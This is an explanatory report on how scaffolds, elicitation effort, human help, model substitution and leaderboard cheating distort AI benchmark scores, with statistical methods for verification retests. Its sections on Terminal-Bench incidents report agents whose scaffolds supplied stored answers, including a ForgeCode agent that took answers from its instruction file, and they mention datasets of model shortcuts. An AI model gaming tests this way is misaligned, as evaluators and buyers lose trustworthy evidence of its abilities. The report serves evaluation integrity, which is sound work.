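A different model scored highest with each scaffold. Switching scaffolds changed each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while models using the same scaffold scored within 5 points of each other. Zhang, Xu and colleagues calculate that the scaffolds produced 7.8 times as much variance as the models, though they don't claim that this ratio holds elsewhere. The ratio is high partly because they chose models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and deliberately made one scaffold bare.

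The evidence that the leading model changes with the scaffold is weaker than the evidence that scaffolds affect scores. The team compared two models across two scaffolds at a time and counted six reversals out of a possible nine, but three of those depend on a lead of half a point. The two runs of each combination agreed to within a point, which suggests that repeating the test on these tasks would give similar results. A different set of 100 tasks could still produce a different ranking.

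Scores may differ less between well-developed scaffolds. Morph reports a September 2026 test by the research centre imec, in which two open models each attempted 64 SWE-bench Pro tasks with the scaffolds Claude Code, Codex and Pi. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 32 or 33 tasks with each. Qwen3.8-27B solved 33, 31 and 28, a spread small enough to be chance. The scaffold had a bigger effect on computing use, as GLM used about twice as much with Claude Code or Pi as with Codex.

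### Whether scaffolds agree on the ranking

In October 2026, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined how well a ranking of models from one scaffold predicts the ranking from another. They analysed nearly 30,000 attempts at tasks from the nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Their measure, inter-scaffold reliability, adapts a statistic for how closely two examiners agree when they mark the same work:

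reliability = (*M* + *T*/*n*) / (*M* + *T*/*n* + *S* + *E*/*n*).

Here *n* is the number of tasks, and each capital letter is a variance, a measure of how widely results spread:

- *M* comes from lasting differences between models.
- *T* comes from models being better at particular tasks. It counts towards agreement because both scaffolds use the same tasks.
- *S* comes from particular models suiting particular scaffolds.
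- *E* is whatever remains, including chance.

A value of 1 would mean that the models compare in exactly the same way under every scaffold, and a value near 0 would mean that the ranking under one scaffold barely predicts the ranking under another. The estimates ranged from 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) on Online-Mind2Web, which tests web browsing, to 0.852 (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers.

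Adding tasks does little to fix low agreement. As *n* grows, *T*/*n* and *E*/*n* shrink towards zero but *S* stays the same, so the reliability approaches *M*/(*M* + *S*). If *M* and *S* are equal, the reliability is only about 0.5 even with a million tasks. Averaging each model's results over several scaffolds helps more. With *k* scaffolds and unlimited tasks, the reliability of the averaged ranking is *M*/(*M* + *S*/*k*). When *M* and *S* are equal, that is 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.80 with four.

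For the nine real benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited extra tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same total number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise reliability more, from about 0.44 to 0.75, because a model that suits one benchmark or scaffold unusually well is less likely to have the same advantage on all of them.

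The individual estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds and, on some benchmarks, hardly any models ran with more than one. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, only one of 13 models ran with both scaffolds, and on the small version of SWE-bench Verified, only two of 24 did. The intervals for the benchmarks with the highest and lowest estimates don't overlap, which is good evidence that agreement is better on some benchmarks than on others, but the exact figures could change a lot with more scaffolds.

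Scores can also change with the scaffold even when the rankings largely agree. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's developers reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Opus 4.5 scored far higher on CORE-Bench with a scaffold based on Claude Code than with the one they had used. The gap was especially large after they corrected some grading errors, which had also lowered the score.

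Hardy and colleagues put the reliability of rankings of fixed model–scaffold pairs at 0.94 to 0.99. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide for someone choosing a complete product, even if it is a poor guide to which model is better.

### What fifteen tasks can show

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also tested scaffolds on τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer service requests. In September 2026 they reported results for three models with each of the benchmark's four official scaffolds on the same 15 tasks. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

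| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling (the model's built-in command format) | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot (worked examples in the prompt) | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act (commands as plain text) | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct (reasoning before each command) | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o's score fell from 0.667 with tool-calling to 0.400 with ReAct, a drop of 0.267, or only four tasks. When the team repeated one configuration, Sonnet 4.6 with tool-calling, under identical settings, the score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, or two tasks. Chance alone can therefore produce a difference half as large as the largest scaffold effect in the study. Nobody reran GPT-4o, whose scores may vary more or less than Sonnet's.

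Fifteen tasks can establish little, as a sign test shows. GPT-4o did better with its best scaffold on six tasks, better with its worst on two, and the same on the other seven. If the scaffold made no difference, each of the eight tasks with different results would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time. The tests for the other two models were also far from significant. The same proportions over 45 tasks would give a split of 18 to 6, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. An evaluator would need roughly 60 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

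The best evidence for a scaffold effect is that all three models did worst with ReAct. If scaffolds made no difference, the same one would come last for all three only about one time in 16. Pooling the three comparisons between best and worst scaffolds favors the best scaffolds by 15 tasks to 5, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. But that calculation counts the same set of 15 tasks three times and uses scaffolds chosen after seeing the results.

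Fifteen tasks are enough to suggest that ReAct suits this benchmark badly, but they can't show that the scaffold changes which model is best. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet under "act" and finished two tasks behind it under ReAct, but Sonnet's own score changed by at least that much when it was rerun. The team calculates that scaffolds accounted for only 2.9% of the variance and models for 0.8%, with chance and differences between tasks making up most of the rest. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues treat the results as estimates, not as a test of a hypothesis.

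### One common scaffold or the best for each model

Evaluators who can't run every model with every scaffold have to choose between using one common scaffold and using the one that suits each model best. CAIS published SWE-bench Pro figures that let readers compare the two policies. It used Terminus-2 as the common scaffold and also ran OpenAI's models with Codex, OpenAI's own coding software.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's own figure |
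|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | Not tested | 53.4% |

The common scaffold, Terminus-2, lowered the OpenAI models' scores by different amounts. Compared with Codex, GPT-5.4 scored about 4 points lower, the mini version 12 and the nano version 15. A buyer who saw only the Terminus-2 scores would think the mini version was 12 points worse than the full model, but with Codex the gap was 4. For the older GPT-5, CAIS found a 25-point gap between the scaffolds.

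With both models on the Terminus-2 scaffold, Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points, while GPT-5.4 led by 4.3 in the developers' own figures. The margin of error for a difference between two scores on 731 tasks is roughly 5 points, so Opus 4.6's lead is probably real, but only with Terminus-2. The developers' figures may also differ in effort settings and in what the models could access.

A common scaffold at least gives every model the same tools and instructions. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, makes this point about a leaderboard that uses one system prompt for every model, and adds that such a test doesn't measure the quality of the different scaffolds. But no common scaffold is neutral, and a leaderboard can also fail to keep to one scaffold. Scale Labs ran the top five models on its public board with mini-swe-agent and many of the others with an older scaffold.

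Using the best scaffold for each model avoids that unfairness but favors the models whose scaffolds have been tuned the most. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a project in which software repeatedly revised a scaffold for GPT-5.4, raising the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. A rival model with an untuned scaffold would look worse, even if the same tuning would have helped it just as much. They also cite a scaffold that its developers had tuned for one model and that scored lower with another.

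The highest score among several scaffolds is partly luck. If ten scaffolds are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. To avoid this, an evaluator can choose the scaffold on practice tasks and then measure the score on different ones. The evaluator must also check that the chosen scaffold doesn't contain answers to the test tasks, as ForgeCode's did.

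Testing models with a simple common scaffold and again with each model's best scaffold is a useful check on which model is better, though neither test is enough alone. If the same model leads both times, it is reasonable to credit the lead to the model. If the order changes, as it may have for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the evaluator can rank only the combinations of model and scaffold.

### Budgeting for elicitation

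Finding a model's best scaffold is part of elicitation. There is always another prompt or tool to try, so an evaluator has to decide how much effort is enough. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) shows one way to check whether that effort was enough. METR normally uses its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop of actions and results, while Triframe has several copies of the model propose and rate each action. Critics suspected that the same models would reach much longer time horizons with commercial coding software.

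METR ran Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and compared the results with its earlier ones from ReAct. It did the same for GPT-5, comparing Codex with Triframe. It then repeatedly drew random samples from the results to see how easily chance could change the outcome. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is practically a tie, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

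METR also looked for faults that could have made the commercial scaffolds seem worse than they were. It read transcripts from tasks on which the commercial scaffolds had done much worse than METR's own, and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. It rescored those runs and also searched all the runs for cheating.

To check whether the token budget was large enough, METR plotted how the score rose as the agents used more tokens. A curve that levels off suggests the budget is sufficient. The curve for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the test with 32 million. The time horizon barely changed, and METR concluded that the budget was probably not a large factor.

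These results come from two models and METR's own tasks, and they don't contradict the large gaps CAIS found on SWE-bench Pro. Commercial scaffolds may also be at a disadvantage when nobody supervises the agent. GPT-5 often finished a run in Codex by offering further help, even though no user was present. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but submitted it instead of trying another approach.

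An elicitation budget has to cover tuning as well as the runs. To compare models fairly, an evaluator could allow each one the same number of staff hours and prompt revisions, and stop early only when several revisions in a row fail to improve its score on the practice tasks. Equal token limits are not necessarily fair, because some models use more tokens for the same work. METR gave 16 million tokens to GPT-5 and 8 million to Opus 4.5. A dollar limit is easier to compare, but it favours cheap models.

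The evaluator should publish the budget and the practice scores along with the result. If the practice score was still rising when the budget ran out, the final score is probably below what the model can do. This matters most when someone uses a low score as evidence that a model is safe.

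## Finding human help and confirming which model answered

A scaffold can also contain answers to the test. The person reporting the score may have picked the best of several attempts or corrected the output, and the answers may have come from a different model than the one named.

### Answers in the scaffold

Terminal-Bench has published four incidents involving submissions to its leaderboards.

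| Submission | What happened | Submitter's explanation | Organizers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OB-1, by OpenBlock | The team changed the tasks' time limits | The team didn't know this was cheating | Asked for a new run with the correct limits |
| OB-1, by OpenBlock | The agent's program file contained encrypted solutions | None given, but the team apologized publicly | Removed the entry |
| Pilot, by QuantFlow | The agent's setup uploaded each task's tests | An accident in adapting the team's own testing code | Removed the entry and invited a new one |
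| ForgeCode | The agent saved solutions from the internet in its instruction file | None given | Gave those attempts zero |

The changed time limits seem to have been the least serious. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), OB-1 was again the highest-scoring agent after it ran with the correct limits.

ForgeCode led the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard with 81.8% when Stein and colleagues examined its transcripts in spring 2026. Its scaffold loaded an instruction file, AGENTS.md, into the prompt before each task. In one task, the agent had to name the text-embedding model that had led a Scandinavian leaderboard in August 2025. Its research didn't support its final answer, which it took from the file. The file contained a note that an earlier run had failed by naming another model "instead of the expected GritLM/GritLM-7B". In a second task, the agent had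 to work out from data how the variables in a statistical network were connected. In all five attempts, it skipped the analysis and wrote down the correct network, which it attributed to its "guidelines".

Stein and colleagues concluded that the developer had planted these answers, but according to Terminal-Bench, the agent built the file itself and downloaded solutions into it. The note about the failed run looks more like feedback from a graded attempt than a downloaded solution. A developer could have added it by hand, or the scaffold could have carried it over automatically. Stein and colleagues knew of no published copy of the files, so outsiders can't settle the question. The model didn't work out the answer in either case, but a planted answer gives more reason to distrust the rest of the submission.

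Stein and colleagues replaced every ForgeCode run that mentioned the instruction file or "project guidelines", which was 110 of the 364 passes, with the same model's results in another scaffold. This lowered ForgeCode's score from 81.8% to 71.7% and its rank from first to fourteenth. However, many of the files seemed to hold only ordinary advice, such as how to install software, and the team confirmed cheating in just nine passes. A score of 81.8% with 364 passes implies 445 attempts, so counting only those nine as failures gives 355 / 445, or 79.8%. The leaked answers were therefore worth at least 2 points and perhaps as many as 10, though the larger figure also includes whatever the scaffold's legitimate advice contributed.

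Terminal-Bench now requires a transcript for every passing attempt, and an AI reviewer reads them all. Submitters can challenge its findings, and the organizers promised to publish the reviewer so that teams can check their runs before entering. Automatic checks look for altered settings. The organizers decide case by case whether a team that cheated may enter again. Published transcripts also let outsiders look for problems later. Hamin and Edelman point out that people used SWE-bench's publicly archived transcripts to measure how much the stored-history loophole had affected its leaderboard.

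Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench, offers 1,000 labelled attempts for testing AI reviewers. They include 469 examples of cheating through the scaffold and 373 of shortcuts by the model, but only 154 clean attempts. If a reviewer wrongly flagged 5% of the clean attempts, the margin of error on that rate would be more than 3 percentage points, which matters on a leaderboard where most attempts are clean.

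A transcript doesn't always show what the scaffold supplied. In the network task, the instruction file was in the model's prompt but not in the transcript, and only the agent's remark about guidelines revealed it. Encrypted solutions look like random data to anyone who inspects the program. Evaluators should record the full prompt as the model received it and try the scaffold on new tasks of the same kind, where stored answers won't help. They can also swap in a much weaker model. If the weaker model still passes the hardest tasks, the answers are probably in the scaffold.

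### Choosing, steering and repairing

People can also raise a score without supplying answers, by running the model several times on each task and reporting only the best attempt. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt will succeed at least once in five independent attempts 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), so it would appear to solve about two-thirds of the tasks.

The extra attempts help only if a person or program can tell which one is right. A person who picks one of the five at random still has a 20% chance of success, so the other 47 points depend on recognizing a correct answer. If a proof checker that any user could run picks the answer, it is part of the scaffold, and "67% with five attempts" is a fair claim. If an expert picks it, the expert deserves part of the credit. If the evaluator picks it using the benchmark's hidden tests, the score depends on information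 that no user would have.

Evaluators can't reliably convert a best-of-five score into a single-attempt score, because the conversion depends on how difficulty varies across tasks. A model that solves every task 20% of the time would score about 67% on best of five. A model that solves half the tasks 40% of the time and never solves the rest also averages 20% on a single attempt, but its best-of-five score would be only 46%. Evaluators therefore have to record every attempt, including abandoned ones.

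When a person steers a run midway, their message usually appears in the transcript. An evaluator can measure its effect by restarting copies of the model from just before the message and sending the message to only half of them. If 12 of 20 copies succeed with the message and 3 of 20 succeed without it, the message raised the success rate from 15% to 60%. Human repairs to the finished work are easier to miss because they happen after the transcript ends. The evaluator can measure their effect by grading both the original output and the repaired version.

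People can also steer a model by choosing which questions to ask, and this help is harder to measure. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) describes using Claude to find applications for a physics toolkit in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. The connections Claude found were often correct but uninteresting at first, so Schwartz worked with experts in those fields to steer the work towards questions they cared about. A test that scored only the calculations would not measure this contribution.

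Mathematicians have started to document what people and AI systems each contribute to their work. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, a Google DeepMind paper from February 2026, proposes "human-AI interaction cards", which set out the important exchanges behind a result. One example is a proof by Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo of bounds on independent sets, which are sets of points in a network with no direct links between them. DeepMind's system suggested the overall strategy and the two mathematicians turned it into a rigorous proof, so the result supports a claim about the people and the system together. A card depends on the honesty and memory of the people who fill it in, so the complete transcript is better evidence.

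### The dispute over a CRISPR-like enzyme system

Human direction became a public issue on 23 September 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene sits next to a row of repeated DNA that resembles the pattern that led biologists to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the discovery as autonomous, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

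*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the preprint's account of the search. The scientists gave Claude Mythos 5 a single brief to find new systems of this enzyme type in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The agents then worked without human input for 21.5 hours across 949 sessions and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent noticed repeats "by eye" while reading raw DNA, then counted them and searched the literature.

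Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the discovery matched unpublished work by Mestre's team. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that the team had studied the enzymes since 2022 and had shared unpublished information with Claude. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that information. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

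Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) summarizes a later interview in which Mestre called it "essentially the same finding" but did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work. Mestre thought it more plausible that the search had relied on much more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said such systems do "grunt work" well when experts direct them.

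Anthropic's own descriptions also differ. In its announcement, the company said its scientists were involved only in the initial prompt and the laboratory work. But the technical report, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, describes a second phase after the search in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

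If the technical report is accurate, nobody pointed the agents to the repeats during those 21.5 hours. This doesn't establish autonomous discovery, because the brief may have contained help and choosing which of the 19 reports to pursue required expert judgment. Outsiders could check much of this if Anthropic published the exact brief, the transcripts and a list of any earlier searches.

Those records would not settle the other disagreements. Only Anthropic's training records could show whether Claude had learned of the pattern from Mestre's team during training. Mestre's dated drafts could show who noticed the repeats first, but even if Mestre's team did, Claude could still have found them independently.

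### When the tested model isn't the one on offer

Matt Shumer, who ran the AI writing company HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B in September 2024 and called it the world's top open-source model, but people questioned whether the tested model was the one he had released. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran the published weights and got much lower scores than Shumer had announced. It got better results through a private connection that Shumer provided, but couldn't check which model was answering. Users then reported signs that a public version of the service was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, later denied serving another company's model and said a bug in the testing code had inflated some of the original scores.

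In April 2025, Meta advertised that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked second on the user-voted leaderboard Chatbot Arena. The votes were real, but users had cast them for an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when the site added it. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but the site's operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules.

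Outsiders could detect both discrepancies because the weights were published and they could run the model themselves. When the weights are secret, evaluators have to rely on the model name the service gives, which may refer to several models.

When a service routes requests among models, its score combines their results. Suppose a product solves 80% of tasks overall, and a substitute model handles a fifth of them and solves 60% of those. The main model then solved (80 − 0.2 × 60) / 0.8, or 85%, of the tasks it kept. It might have done better or worse on the rest, because a safety filter or router doesn't select tasks at random. Even calculating the 85% requires a record of which model answered each request. Anthropic tells users when Opus 4.8 replaces Fable 5, so evaluators can record that switch.

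### Testing which model a service runs

The name a model gives when asked is poor evidence of which model answered. The operator can write a name into the prompt, and a model trained on another model's output may give that model's name.

A better method is to compare the service's answers with those of a trusted copy. Language models choose words partly at random, with probabilities that differ from model to model. For example, an evaluator could ask each one 100 times for a random number from 1 to 10. If the trusted copy answers "7" 60 times and the service does so 40 times, identical models would produce a gap that large only about 1 time in 200. Real tests combine many prompts and compare longer answers.

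In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used this approach to check 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. In 11 cases, the answers followed a different pattern from those of Meta's published weights. A swapped model could explain this, but so could a compressed copy of the same model, a hidden instruction or a different randomness setting. Those differences can also matter to someone trying to reproduce a score.

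Occasional substitution is much harder to detect. If only one request in ten goes to a different model, the 20-point gap in the example shrinks to 2 points. The number of answers needed grows with the square of that reduction, so the evaluator would need about 10,000 from each source instead of 100. A service could also recognize the identity checks and send only those to the genuine model. Mixing them with the benchmark tasks makes this harder.

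An evaluator may have no trusted copy of a proprietary model to compare with, but can still collect answers during the evaluation and repeat the prompts on the public product later. A difference would suggest that the developer had changed something, although it wouldn't show what.

Secure hardware could give stronger evidence. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) proposes checking that a secure processor holds the same code and weights during an evaluation as in later use. If the processor's signed hashes match, the files are identical. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions soon, but warned that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. They also suggest that physical inspection of data centres can often substitute for missing technology. The customer would also need proof that each answer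 came from that processor, since a router could send requests elsewhere.

None of this rules out hidden tools, because a service can run the right model and still give it web search or a calculator on its own computers. To test for web access, an evaluator can publish a page with an invented fact and ask about it. A correct answer means the fact reached the model somehow, and the page's visitor log may show when. To test for hidden code execution, the evaluator can ask for the hash of a random string. Working out a standard hash in text takes thousands of steps, so a correct answer after a few words almost certainly came from a program. A wrong answer or refusal proves little, because the service may use tools only for some requests. The evaluator should therefore also get the developer to state in writing which tools were active.

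### Person alone, model alone and both together

A human uplift study compares how people perform with and without the model. To also measure what the people contribute, the evaluator adds a third condition in which the model works alone. All three conditions should use equally difficult tasks and the same time limit. The evaluator assigns people to conditions at random, because someone who has solved a task by hand can't then attempt it for the first time with the model.

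Suppose people alone solve 30% of the tasks, the model alone solves 50%, and both together solve 65%. Giving people the model adds 35 points, while giving the model human help adds 15. A safety assessor who wants to know how much the model would help an attacker needs the 35-point figure, and a company deciding whether to keep a person involved needs the 15-point one. These gains add up to 50, not 65, so they can't be treated as the model's and the people's shares of the joint score.

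If the person and the model succeed independently of each other, at least one of them solves 1 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%, of the tasks. Two separate attempts and a reliable way to pick the correct answer would therefore match the joint score of 65%, so that score isn't evidence that working together helped. The evaluator would need a joint score clearly above 65% to credit the collaboration itself.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a study of 50 doctors, Goh and colleagues (2024) compared doctors without GPT-4, doctors with it, and GPT-4 alone. Doctors scored 74% on written cases with their usual reference sources and 76% when they could also use GPT-4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. This suggests that the doctors often failed to benefit from what the model could do, which comparing only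 the two groups of doctors would not have shown. However, the researchers wrote the prompt used to test GPT-4 alone, so even that score depended partly on human prompting.

The same comparison would help clarify the enzyme dispute. One group of biologists could search the database with ordinary software, and another could direct Claude. In a third condition, Claude would work from a brief written by someone with no special knowledge of these enzymes. All three would need to search for systems that nobody in the experiment already knew about. If Claude found as many systems with the non-expert's brief as with the biologists' direction, the case for crediting the model would be much stronger.

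## Retesting on fresh tasks under supervision

Testers can seal a run, read transcripts and confirm which model answered, but each of these checks addresses only some causes of score inflation. A verification test can detect inflation without identifying its cause, because an inflated score should fall when the model is retested on new tasks under supervision. Scores also vary from one test to the next without any inflation, so the tester needs a rule for deciding when a drop is too large to be chance.

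### Guo and Drasgow's Z-test

In 2010 Guo and Drasgow proposed a rule for adaptive tests, which give each estimate of a candidate's ability, θ, a standard error, SE. Sanz and colleagues state it as

*Z* = (θᵤ − θᵥ) / √(SEᵤ² + SEᵥ²),

where *u* stands for the unsupervised test and *v* for the verification test. If a candidate's ability was the same both times, *Z* varies around zero in roughly a bell curve and exceeds 2.326 only 1% of the time. A tester who accepts a 1% risk of flagging an honest candidate therefore flags anyone above that line. The rule ignores candidates who do better under supervision.

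Suppose a candidate's estimated ability is 1.0 at home, with a standard error of 0.18, and 0.0 under supervision, with a standard error of 0.37. Then *Z* = 1.0 / 0.41 = 2.43, just above the threshold. The supervised test contributes about four-fifths of the variance because it is so short, so a longer home test would hardly improve precision.

Very short tests can also produce very large standard errors, because a candidate who gets almost every question wrong gives the software little information about how low their ability is. When Aguado and colleagues simulated a ten-question retest, the weakest candidates had an average standard error of 5.19, which would make any plausible drop look like chance. They capped standard errors at 1 and called the result the Modified Z-test. Sanz and colleagues point out that the choice of 1 is arbitrary.

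### Likelihood-ratio tests and their power

A likelihood-ratio test uses all the answers from both tests and compares two explanations of them. In the first, the candidate had one ability throughout. In the second, the candidate had one ability at home and another under supervision. The software finds the abilities that make the answers most probable under each explanation, and takes the ratio of the two probabilities:

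Λ = (probability with one ability) / (probability with two abilities).

If one ability explains the answers nearly as well as two, Λ is close to 1 and −2 log Λ is close to 0. The tester takes the square root of −2 log Λ, gives it a plus sign if the home score was higher, and compares it with 2.326.

Sanz and colleagues compared five such statistics on 91,000 simulated candidates, 13,000 of them honest. Each candidate answered 20 English listening questions at home and 10 under supervision. The table gives the share of candidates each statistic flagged. A "unit" is one point on the ability scale, and the simulated candidates' abilities ranged from −3 to 3.

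| Statistic | Honest candidates | Ability 0, gained 1 unit | Ability 0, gained 2 units | Ability 1, gained 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-test with capped errors | 1.2% | 45.8% | 95.1% | 20.4% |
| Z-test with both errors calculated at one shared ability | 0.7% | 26.2% | 86.2% | 19.2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.0% | 47.0% | 95.8% | 27.0% |
| Score test, based on the slope of the likelihood | 2.1% | 56.3% | 98.1% | 38.4% |
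| Likelihood ratio corrected for short tests | 1.4% | 48.2% | 96.0% | 26.5% |

The score test caught the most cheats here, but it also flagged about twice as many honest candidates as it should have. Sanz and colleagues recommend the corrected likelihood ratio, although across all conditions it caught only 2.6 percentage points more cheats than the Z-test and half a point more than the ordinary likelihood ratio.

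The choice of statistic matters less than how much the candidate gained and whether the questions are hard enough. The hardest question in the listening test has a difficulty of only 1.16, so the test can't measure strong candidates precisely, and every method missed most candidates whose ability rose from 1 to 2. A retest for a strong AI model likewise needs tasks that the model sometimes fails.

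Testers can also vary the length of the retest. According to Business and Management INK's *Unproctored Internet Test Verification* (2011), Makransky and Glas simulated a retest that stops as soon as the evidence is clear enough. It was almost four times shorter than a fixed-length retest and caught just as many cheats. A similar rule could let AI evaluators use fewer of their secret tasks, but they would have to set it in advance. Checking an ordinary Z-test after every task and stopping at the first significant result would raise the false-alarm rate well above 1%.

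### Two hiring programmes with different results

Aguado and colleagues applied the Modified Z-test to real candidates at the Spanish company. The candidates took eCAT-Grammar, which shows sentences with missing words and four options for filling the gap. They answered 30 questions at home, and 954 of those who passed then answered 10 under supervision. Anyone the Modified Z-test flagged answered 20 more.

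If all 954 candidates were honest, a check with a 1% error rate would flag about 10 of them. It flagged 132 (13.84%), and the extra questions cleared only five of those.

Response times are also good evidence that the flagged candidates' home scores were too high. These candidates spent 5.78 seconds longer on each supervised question than expected for people with the ability they had shown at home, but they were not significantly slower than people with the ability they showed under supervision. The response times can't show whether candidates had help from another person at home or used a dictionary.

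The check must also have missed some cheats. In simulations for this test, among candidates who gained one unit, it caught 54% of those with an ability of 0 and 60% of those with an ability of 1. It caught only 13% to 19% of weaker candidates, but few of them would have passed the first stage. If the real cheats mostly gained one unit, their true share is 22% to 24%, after correcting for missed cheats in the same way as for an AI reviewer's errors. If they mostly gained two units, the check would have caught about 85% of them, and their true share is about 15%.

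Raising the accepted error rate to 5% would catch at least 75% of cheats in almost every simulated condition, but would also flag up to 16% of honest candidates in the weakest groups. A false flag does little harm when its only consequence is 20 more questions.

Kantrowitz and Dainis got a very different result in 2014. Russiello reports in *How often do people really cheat during online pre-employment tests?* that their study covered more than 4,000 retests of an adaptive ability test. According to Aguado and colleagues, Kantrowitz and Dainis flagged 6.4% of candidates at the 5% level and 1.8% at the 1% level. Honest candidates alone could account for most of those flags. Even the small excess may not be cheating, because a test's real error rate can differ from its nominal one. For example, the Modified Z-test wrongly flagged up to 2.9% of some simulated groups at the 1% level. Lievens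 and Burke also found negligible score drops under supervision in a large testing programme, in *Dealing with the threats inherent in unproctored Internet testing of cognitive ability* (2011).

The type of test probably explains part of the contrast, since a candidate can look up English grammar more easily than the answer to a reasoning problem. Aguado and colleagues add that the Spanish company had not warned candidates about a retest, because it decided to hold one only after the first stage had begun. They also suspect candidates felt free to cheat because they knew the jobs wouldn't really require English. Nobody varied these conditions separately, so their individual effects are unknown.

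### Regression to the mean

The Spanish company retested only people who had passed, so luck on the first test could explain part of the drop. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean, and Koizumi, In'nami and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing L2 proficiency growth*, note that researchers who test people before and after some event rarely allow for it. An honest candidate's expected second score is

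average + *r* × (first score − average),

where *r* is the reliability of the first test, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people.

In the Spanish study, home scores averaged 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.79. A standard error of about 0.2 implies a reliability of about 0.94. The flagged candidates averaged 1.81 at home, so honest people with the same scores would average about 1.76 on a retest, a drop of 0.05. The flagged candidates averaged 0.32 on the full supervised test, a drop of 1.49, which is far too large for luck on the first test to explain.

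Luck on the second test matters more here, because the company flagged people for doing badly on ten questions and some of them were unlucky. Their average rose from −0.24 after those ten questions to 0.32 after 20 more. An employer who stopped at ten would have overestimated the drop by more than half a unit.

When AI evaluators retest only the top model on a leaderboard, its score will tend to fall because of regression to the mean. If ten models each have a true success rate of 80%, the best of them will score about 83% on a 500-task benchmark by chance, and will probably score about 80% on a retest. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing which models to retest before they see the scores. They don't have to worry about practice gains like those Glaze measured, provided the model's weights stay the same and it keeps no memory between runs.

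### The same calculation for an AI model

If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Suppose the model solves 400 of 500 public tasks, and the evaluator then gives it 60 new ones in a sealed run.

| | Public tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 400 of 500 | 39 of 60 |
| Score | 80% | 65% |
| Standard error | 1.79 points | 6.16 points |

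The drop is 15 points, so

*Z* = 15 / √(1.79² + 6.16²) = 15 / 6.41 = 2.34.

That is barely past the 1% threshold of 2.326. If the model had solved 40 of the new tasks instead of 39, *Z* would have been 2.10. The likelihood ratio gives a slightly stronger result. The scores are about 25 times as probable with a separate success rate for each set as with a single rate of 78.4%. This ratio corresponds to 2.53 on the same scale as *Z*. Since the methods can disagree near the threshold, the evaluator should choose one beforehand.

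A significant result also leaves the size of the gap very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points to 28. And a test this small often misses real inflation. If the public score is 10 points too high, the model will still pass the check about three times in four. For an 80% chance of detecting the problem at the 1% level, the evaluator would need roughly this many new tasks:

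| Real gap from a public score of 80% | New tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 65 |
| 15 points | 120 |
| 10 points | 310 |
| 5 points | No number is enough |

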